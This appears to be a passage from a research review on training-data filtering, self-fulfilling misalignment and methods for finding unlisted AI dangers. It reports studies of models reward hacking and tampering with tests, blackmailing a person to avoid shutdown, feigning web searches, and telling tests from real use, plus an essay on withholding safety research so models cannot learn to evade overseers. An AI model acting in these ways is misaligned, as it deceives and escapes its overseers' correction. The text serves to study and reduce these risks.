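A filtered model may also retain some of the ability without any further training. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The model's output predicted almost nothing about mutations in human viruses (a correlation of 0.03), which agreed with what its developers had reported. But when the researchers made predictions from the model's internal activity instead, the correlation rose to about 0.16, roughly the same as for the original ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

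Evo 2 accounts for only part of the 0.16 correlation, because the researchers' method also used laboratory measurements of viral proteins. When they applied the method to Llama 3.1, a general language model with no training on genetic sequences, the correlation was about 0.10. Evo 2 did roughly 50% better, so it had apparently learned something relevant, though less than one might infer from the 0.16 alone. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and write that their findings don't show that the model poses a real-world threat.

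Even a weak signal matters when interpreting a data exclusion. Evo 2's developers removed the viruses from its training data, checked its output and found nothing useful, yet the model still contained some usable information, which could have come from the sequences they kept. Human viruses use the same genetic code and amino acids as the cells they infect, and a mutation that would wreck a bacterial protein may wreck a viral one for similar reasons. Similarities of this kind presumably also explain why ESM3-open predicted the shapes of viral proteins so well.

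The absence of data from training is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks facts found only in that data, but much weaker evidence that it lacks a skill that depends on general rules. A developer who wants to claim that an ability is gone has to test for that ability, preferably in more than one way.

Outsiders could run such tests on Evo 2 because its developers had published the model and said what they left out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if its training data is secret.

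### Comparison with language models

The protein results agree with the language-model experiments on several points. Filtering hurt performance on the removed subject far more than on others, a narrow filter achieved much of what a broad one did, and the effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford also found.

Filtering seems to reduce language models' dangerous knowledge more than protein models' skill with viruses. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter reduced a language model to guessing on dangerous biology when it couldn't see the answer options, while the filtered protein models kept much of their skill. One likely reason is that a language model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a reagent, from general knowledge, whereas proteins of all kinds follow many of the same rules. The tests also differ, since a weak language model can easily score no better than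 guessing on a hard exam, but success at predicting amino acids is a matter of degree.

Text filters also look more durable, judging by how long O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted further training, but the difference may be smaller than that suggests. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter on those models would also take little computation for someone who already had suitable text. Finding that text may be the harder part for language models, because somebody has to collect and select documents on a dangerous subject, while protein sequences are already in public databases in a standard format.

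A protein model like ESM-2 can't use a paper placed in its prompt, as a filtered language model can, so it is mostly unable to regain the missing knowledge that way. However, some newer protein models look up related sequences as they run, and Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would protect less well in those models.

The evidence conflicts on whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Larger protein models needed more retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover the lost performance, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for text. Protein models of every size trained on the same amount of data, which may explain some of the difference.

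## Experiments on what models learn from writing about AI

Developers filter out virology to limit a model's capabilities, but training text can also affect how it tends to behave. A typical corpus includes novels about computers that turn against their makers, news stories about chatbots behaving badly, and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its testers. None of this helps anyone make a weapon, so a filter for dangerous knowledge leaves it in. A model might still learn from it that AI systems deceive people and seek power, and then behave that way itself.

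Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned if it tends to act against what its developers intend. When a prompt tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would write, based partly on what it learned about AI assistants from its training data. A harmless example is the model that answered in German when prompted as Pangolin, the fictional German-speaking chatbot.

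### Documents about cheating

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might tamper with the tests instead. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model can pick up this habit from descriptions of it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of fictional documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set included demonstrations of reward hacking.

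The researchers trained several pretrained models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one. They gave the models tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review. In the largest model of the series, the cheating documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the honest ones lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the cheating documents, and the researchers don't know why.

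Tampering with a program's tests was much rarer. A smaller model trained on the cheating documents tried it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the same model without them.

The cheating documents were also far more concentrated than they would be in an ordinary corpus. They totaled 150 million tokens, and the models were trained on them three times. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

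Realistic post-training then removed the worst effects. Test tampering fell to zero or close to it, and deception returned to normal under all but one of the methods the team tried. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained.

However, post-training may hide a tendency without removing it. In another experiment, the team took models that showed very little interest in reward after post-training and trained them in an artificial setting that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but those previously trained on the cheating documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

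### Changing what a corpus says about AI

Hu and colleagues took pretrained models and trained them on additional documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed about 9% of the corpus, consisting of documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000.

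The other two models were trained on all the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by language models, equal to about 1% of the training data. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehave, while the other's described AI systems that behave well, often after considering a worse action.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers a good action and a bad one. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the extra documents covered situations like those in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

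| Training data | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good documents had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI also helped, but less. Doing both had about the same effect as adding the documents alone.

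The evidence that bad documents make a model worse is weaker. These documents raised the misbehaviour score by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would choose the bad action 50% of the time. A score of 51% therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to prefer misbehaviour.

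Each question gives the model two written options to choose from, which is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. But a fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What survived post-training

The benefit of the good documents lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models in the same way, then asked the article questions again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained with good documents did so 9% of the time. A model that got the documents only in the last 1% of its training did nearly as well as one that had them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage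 points.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had learned from the bad documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Perhaps post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned a clear representation of it. But when the team added bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

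In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on either the same good documents or the same bad ones, then trained it extensively in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effects.

On the original questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either set usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. The three models had similar average scores on tasks where they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making the subject of misbehaving AI more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behaved.

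Anthropic reports more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. They used a test in which the model is shown that people plan to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail one of them. The training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

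The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's similar blackmail test was its only chat test where models trained on the good documents clearly did better than those trained on the bad ones. Anthropic also wrote its documents specifically about the character it wanted Claude to have, and followed them with training towards the same goal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models can adopt different values after identical training, depending on which description of their intended values they trained on beforehand.

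Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's expectations of AI most likely came from science fiction. As evidence, they point out that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This result fits their explanation, but they didn't train a model without science fiction. Good stories might improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories did not cause the problem.

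Documents can also change what a model says about a subject without having the intended effect on its behaviour. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, sometimes become misaligned in unrelated ways. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise can prevent that wider misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke of reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged in a debate.

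The researchers next rewarded the model for passing programming tests that were themselves wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. The documents made misalignment worse. Models trained on them had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without them. But when other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more easily than they can override an old one.

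These studies make it hard to say how much harm ordinary writing about AI does. Such writing can affect a model's behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on when the model learns from it and what training follows. A developer who asks a model about its values straight after pretraining may learn little about how it will act later.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

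Research on hateful and abusive language helps explain why bad documents sometimes lead to better models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic language while the model generates text.

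| Method of reducing toxicity | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

(The scale runs from 0 to 100.)

The model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Li and colleagues think this is because a model with few examples of toxic language represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, its representation of toxicity becomes more distinct. The models also got better at recognising toxic text as its share of the corpus grew.

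But steering worked best with around 10% toxic text and less well above that. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. The best proportion could be quite different for a much larger model.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a related problem in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for safety, trained a model only on the safest ones, and taught it to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it further on ordinary mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals. Afterwards, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. The difference is modest, but filtering is supposed to lower compliance.

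Rewriting unsafe pages worked better than removing them. When Maini and colleagues added versions that explained the dangers, the rate fell to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and lessons on why the behaviour was harmful to 20%. The best result, about 8%, came when they also marked unsafe passages with a special tag.

### Precise facts and broad tendencies

These findings seem to contradict the experiments in which filters kept dangerous biology out of language models. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents but not for broad tendencies, which would explain the difference. A model can't follow a laboratory method without having learned the steps, but it needs no rare information to be rude or to do what a malicious user asks, and examples of both are all over the web.

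The distinction is useful but not absolute. Before any post-training, Tice and colleagues' filter reduced a tendency by about a third on the article questions and almost half on the textbook questions. But the filter had to remove an entire subject to do this, and adding good examples worked much better.

Filtering for tendencies may be even harder in post-training, where much of the data consists of answers written by another model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted behaviour in Google's Gemini models, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both behaviours, but dropping the prompts from the data did not. The behaviour presumably also came from answers that looked harmless and stayed in the data. *Automated Subtle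 Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Whether to leave out AI safety research

Some people would go further and remove research on AI safety from the training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an online essay, focuses less on the risk that a model will imitate bad behaviour than on the risk that it will learn how to get away with it. ("ML" stands for machine learning.) To deceive its overseers reliably, a model would need to know that it is an AI in training, how training changes it, what testers look for, and how to tell a test from real use, and much of this information is public.

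The essay's simplest proposal is to leave machine-learning papers and the main websites for discussing AI safety out of the training data. By the essay's guess, this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. According to the essay, a superintelligent system might work out the rest, but even an imperfect filter would make deception harder and have little downside.

Removing text about AI from the training data may well reduce a model's general ability only slightly. Tice and colleagues' model without text about AI averaged 48% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. But those tests didn't measure whether a model could help with research on AI safety, and a model trained without any text about the field would probably be worse at it. This matters because some plans for making AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the research.

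The essay proposes checking the filtered model for safety first, then training a specialised version on the missing research under close supervision. This is plausible, since Rathi and Radford found that a developer can add withheld material back fairly efficiently. But the specialised model would have information about the tests, and researchers would also rely on it to find problems in other models. The essay therefore proposes withholding the most sensitive details, such as exact testing procedures, from that version too.

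Another drawback is that a model may understand its own failings less well. Li and colleagues' models recognised toxic language better after seeing more of it, and Tice and colleagues' good documents often described an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. A model that has never learned about deceptive AI might be worse at noticing deception in another model's work, or at recognising when it should be careful itself. Nobody has shown this for deception, but the results on toxicity make it a reasonable concern.

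A narrower filter would avoid much of this downside. One reader of the essay suggested using a language model to find text on topics such as how developers will test AI systems for deception. If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, filtering should also work best on this kind of text, because the details of a particular test are precise facts that appear in few documents, unlike the widespread idea that an AI might lie. Tice and colleagues similarly think filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. But a model with a web browser could look up anything public, so developers would also have to keep the details of their most important tests unpublished.

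## Searching for dangers that nobody listed

Even a secret test covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Filters have the same limit, because somebody has to name a topic, such as virology or AI safety research, before a program can look for it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a long catalogue of ways that general-purpose AI can go wrong. They think the main challenge in identifying risks is to avoid overlooking any. Experienced specialists and checklists help, but Gipiškis and colleagues warn readers not to treat any checklist as complete, including their own.

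Researchers have published several methods for finding unlisted dangers. Some explore what a finished model can do, some extrapolate from small tests, and others trace a model's answers back to its training data.

### One model testing another

People can't write a task for every combination of subjects, but a language model can write thousands cheaply. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The process runs in a loop:

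1. The scientist receives a sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answer, and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't different enough to be interesting.
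4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the result goes into the archive.

GPT-4o played both parts for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 tasks that were new enough to keep, at about 10 cents each. The tasks ranged from programming to legal interpretation. Some results were surprising, but the ones Lu and colleagues describe are harmless. GPT-4o solved a new version of a famous logic puzzle with 17 clues. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

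Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores matched the reviewers' judgements of the answers with an F1 of 0.86. If the scorer wrongly passed answers as often as it wrongly failed them, about one in seven of the answers it passed would be wrong, and it would fail about one in seven correct answers. In fact it was slightly too lenient, and its scores matched human judgements less well on very difficult tasks, where a new danger would probably appear. In one answer that Lu and colleagues present as a success, GPT-4o seems to contradict itself. It describes a pyramid 3 units tall resting flat on its base, then gives the object's total height as 5.

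The choice of scientist model also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, many of which combined distant fields, such as quantum physics and biology. This is an advantage because a human test writer might never try such combinations. But the search can still miss a danger if no scientist model proposes the right task. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, so there was more to find. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests, not to replace them.

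*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a later program that splits its search between exploring widely and looking closely around failures it has already found. It uses test cases with verifiable answers, which should make the scoring more reliable. However, it looks for things a model gets wrong, so a model that was unexpectedly good at something dangerous would pass.

### Open-ended testing by people

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that scores on standard tests reflect quirks of the test environment as well as a model's ability. It recommends adding long, realistic tasks, such as having AI agents rebuild a substantial piece of software, and introduces CRUX, a project to run them regularly. These tasks are meant to give early warning of new abilities and reveal what automatic grading misses.

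Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview supports this. Researchers had the model attack real software and found a serious danger that had largely not shown up in its scores on older tests. Hacking was already a widely listed danger, though. The reckless behaviour of early versions is closer to an unlisted one, and it also appeared during long, realistic work.

The error rate of open-ended testing is hard to estimate, because that would require knowing what the testers missed. The results also depend on who does the testing and what they think to try.

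### Forecasting a rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong in a set of tests. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same tests by measuring how close each prompt came to producing the behaviour.

Suppose a company doesn't want its customer-service model to answer in rhyme. It tests 1,000 prompts and estimates, for each one, the probability *p* of a rhyming answer. In a typical group of 100 prompts, the highest probability is 1 in 10,000. Among all 1,000, it is 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that −log *p* for the worst prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here −log₁₀ *p* falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters, and the company can extend the trend:

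| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces a rhyme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 49 | Forecast |

Even if the company has never seen a rhyme, it can predict that some customer will eventually send a prompt that fairly often produces one.

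Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for dangerous information and questions that offered the model a chance to seek power. Across all their sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst misuse prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives false reassurance. A simpler statistical method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

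This is decent accuracy for such a hard problem, and the behaviours were realistic. But the method estimates how often a known problem will occur, so the company in the example had to think of rhyming first. The method can reveal an unexpectedly high risk but not an unexpected kind of risk.

The forecast also depends on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models give answers that are far too long or repetitive, using test prompts written by other language models. Their estimates for the same model varied substantially depending on which model wrote the prompts.

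### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models to bring out abilities early. They found that the more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still do better than guessing. They measured how this threshold changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to the handful that someone might put in a prompt.

They tried this on four ordinary tests whose thresholds they already knew. They predicted the model's average penalty per token at each threshold to within about 0.14 bits. But they looked ahead to at most a fourfold increase in computation, so a developer whose next model uses ten times as much would have to extrapolate further.

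In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how the best available models will score on a test at a future date. They first predict how highly people will rate the best chatbots on that date, then convert that rating into a test score. When they checked this method against past results on six tests, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

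In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, with simple tools, and 87% with the best methods for bringing out their abilities. On Cybench, a hacking test, the figures were 55% and 66%. The 33-point gap on the programming test is much larger than the typical forecasting error, so a forecast of a dangerous ability may depend heavily on how hard people will try to bring it out. Like forecasts from general scores, these forecasts need an existing test and earlier models' results on it.

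It is also hard to predict when an ability will appear during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that simple abilities, such as copying text, appeared abruptly and at different times depending on the random numbers a model started with. Larger models acquired these abilities earlier and more often. The timing in one training run therefore does not reliably predict the timing in the next.

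A developer may still get some warning during a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and studied their ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. This ability depends on a component that tracks the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the component typically formed about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared.

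Howe then built an artificial language designed to make the method fail. In all ten runs where the ability could not develop, the component formed anyway and caused a false alarm. A stricter rule that combined several signs produced no false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, so it does not cover dangers that nobody has described.

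### Finding matching text in the corpus

If a model gives a worrying answer, its developers may want to know where in the training data it came from. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a search tool that can help with this for Ai2's open models. They sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so a program can find a phrase without scanning the whole corpus. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and shows up to ten documents that contain each one.

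It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. It runs on one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, without the expensive chips used to train models. A company that keeps its training data secret could easily afford to run the same search privately.

The documents it finds are often only loosely relevant. A language model, whose ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's, rated their relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. The examples are harmless, such as tracing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

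Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The corpus can also be the source of an answer when a search finds no match. No document stated the identity of City 50337, which the model worked out from distances, so a search for the answer would have found nothing useful.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with changed names. For fragments longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

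### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from its training data. The reliable way to find out is to train the model again without the document, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. The usual approximation is:

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(document)

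Each *g* is a gradient, which describes how adjusting each parameter would change the model's prediction penalty on that text. If the adjustments that help the model predict the document also help it produce the answer, the document gets a high score. *H* describes how sharply the penalty on the whole corpus rises as the parameters move, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to adjustments that would raise that penalty sharply.

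*H* has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In larger models, the influential text was more abstractly connected to the answer, but its influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of the key phrases. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in the approximation and, more fundamentally, to the fact that changing a model's parameters doesn't always change its behaviour.

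Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method on cases where they knew what it should find. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, and trained a second model without them. If only the original model had learned the pattern or fact, it had presumably learned it from those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those they had removed.

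| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten that contained it, with the best method |
|---|---|
| Phrases like "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| Choosing between "himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

Some of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" is reasonable evidence that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. But for facts, about two thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Someone looking for the source of a dangerous fact would often get documents that only mention the same subject. A keyword search did worse on facts, but it found the "himself" and "herself" sentences perfectly.

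In the same experiment, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which is a warning for people who filter data. The drop was small partly because the questions were multiple choice, and the filter sometimes made a wrong answer less tempting. For example, a model could more easily pick Prague as the Czech capital once Warsaw was gone from the corpus.

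These were small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences. Even so, the project took 1,730 hours of computing on high-end chips. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 hours just to check its influence scores by retraining. Results on larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time.

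Influence functions have worked better at finding fine-tuning data that makes a model misbehave. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures each example's effect on a general trait, such as malice, instead of on one specific answer. This approach separated harmful examples from harmless ones more cleanly than the standard method. Fine-tuning on only the worst-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than fine-tuning on all of them.

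*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used retraining to confirm that influence scores can identify examples that make a model more or less misaligned. The scores worked better than choosing examples by how wrong and assertive the advice was, though the researchers could not work out what the most harmful examples had in common. This is the best evidence that examining data can reveal a danger nobody knows how to describe. But the researchers had to decide to look for misalignment, and they searched fine-tuning sets that they knew would cause it. Finding a few harmful documents among trillions of tokens of web text would be far harder.

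### Auditing replies to real conversations

None of these studies of training data exposed a danger in a frontier model, but OpenAI found an unlisted problem in such a model by looking through simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues had new models reply to old ChatGPT conversations and also ran an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.

Williams and colleagues tried this audit on GPT-5.1 after its release. It revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. OpenAI could therefore have caught the problem before release. Calculator hacking is a mild form of deception, not a catastrophic risk, and they call the evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT releases they studied,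 so they couldn't measure how often the audit misses such behaviour.

An advantage of this approach is that the model has little reason to suspect a test. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of standard test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, where guessing would be right half the time. Their estimates of how often misbehaviour occurs were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private data.

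The audit can find only problems that occur in the sample. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one of these failures. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, but a developer would first need some idea of which conversations those are.

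## What developers disclose and what rules require

Companies rarely let outsiders see or search the training data of leading models, so outsiders rely mostly on model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. Model cards often contain many pages of test results but only a few sentences about the training data.

### What companies say they removed

OpenAI made one of the clearer disclosures in August 2025, when it released an open-weight model. In the model card, which Goldman quotes, OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused GPT-4o's filters for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it had apparently filtered the data for at least one closed model too.

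This shows that OpenAI thought a filter was worth having, but not how well the filter worked. To judge that, we would need to know how much text it removed, how much hazardous text it missed, and how the model would have performed without it. O'Brien and colleagues published such figures for their own, much weaker models the same month.

Stella Biderman, who co-wrote that study, told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for such experiments but are "incredibly secretive", so outsiders don't know whether they run them. She thinks the companies withhold this information to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright trouble.

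Developers also have a safety reason to keep some details secret. A detailed list of what a filter looks for would show an attacker which material matters most, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. But this doesn't justify withholding totals, such as the removal of 2% of documents or a ten-point drop in a test score, because nobody could build a weapon from those figures.

Other companies have been vaguer. Anthropic mentions that classifiers did some of the filtering for Mythos Preview. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists safety filtering among the steps in preparing the data. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that it removed websites likely to contain unsafe content, adult material or a lot of personal information. Filters like these might remove a guide to making explosives and keep a respectable virology paper, so a phrase like "safety filtering"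 is little evidence that dual-use science was removed.

### Moonshot's comparison

Moonshot published the kind of comparison that these companies left out. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became public the following month. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

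| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew, and traced this to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

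Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That conclusion fits the mid-training data better than it fits the security tasks, which somebody presumably chose to include, perhaps to make the model better at defence.

The cuts had a modest effect. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 47.7 points with them and would have improved by 57.2 without them, so they removed about a sixth of the gain. The same 9.5-point difference looks larger when expressed as a failure rate, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

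The scoring may hide part of the effect. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, which makes strong models look more alike. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would mean that a single attempt succeeded 54% of the time without the cuts and 43% with them. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough illustration.

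The test also seems to be small. All four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. A multiple of 21 would also fit. But if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the cuts, and chance could easily explain that difference.

If the small effect is real, the most likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, especially in a test that gives the model a program's source code and a short hint. Dangerous biology seems to depend more on specific facts, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues' filters worked much better. To filter out hacking ability, a developer might have to remove so much code from the training data that the model could no longer program.

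However, there are other explanations. Moonshot may have missed a lot of relevant material, since a model can learn much the same things from an ordinary bug report as from an article on attacks. The cuts also came after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered the whole corpus from the start.

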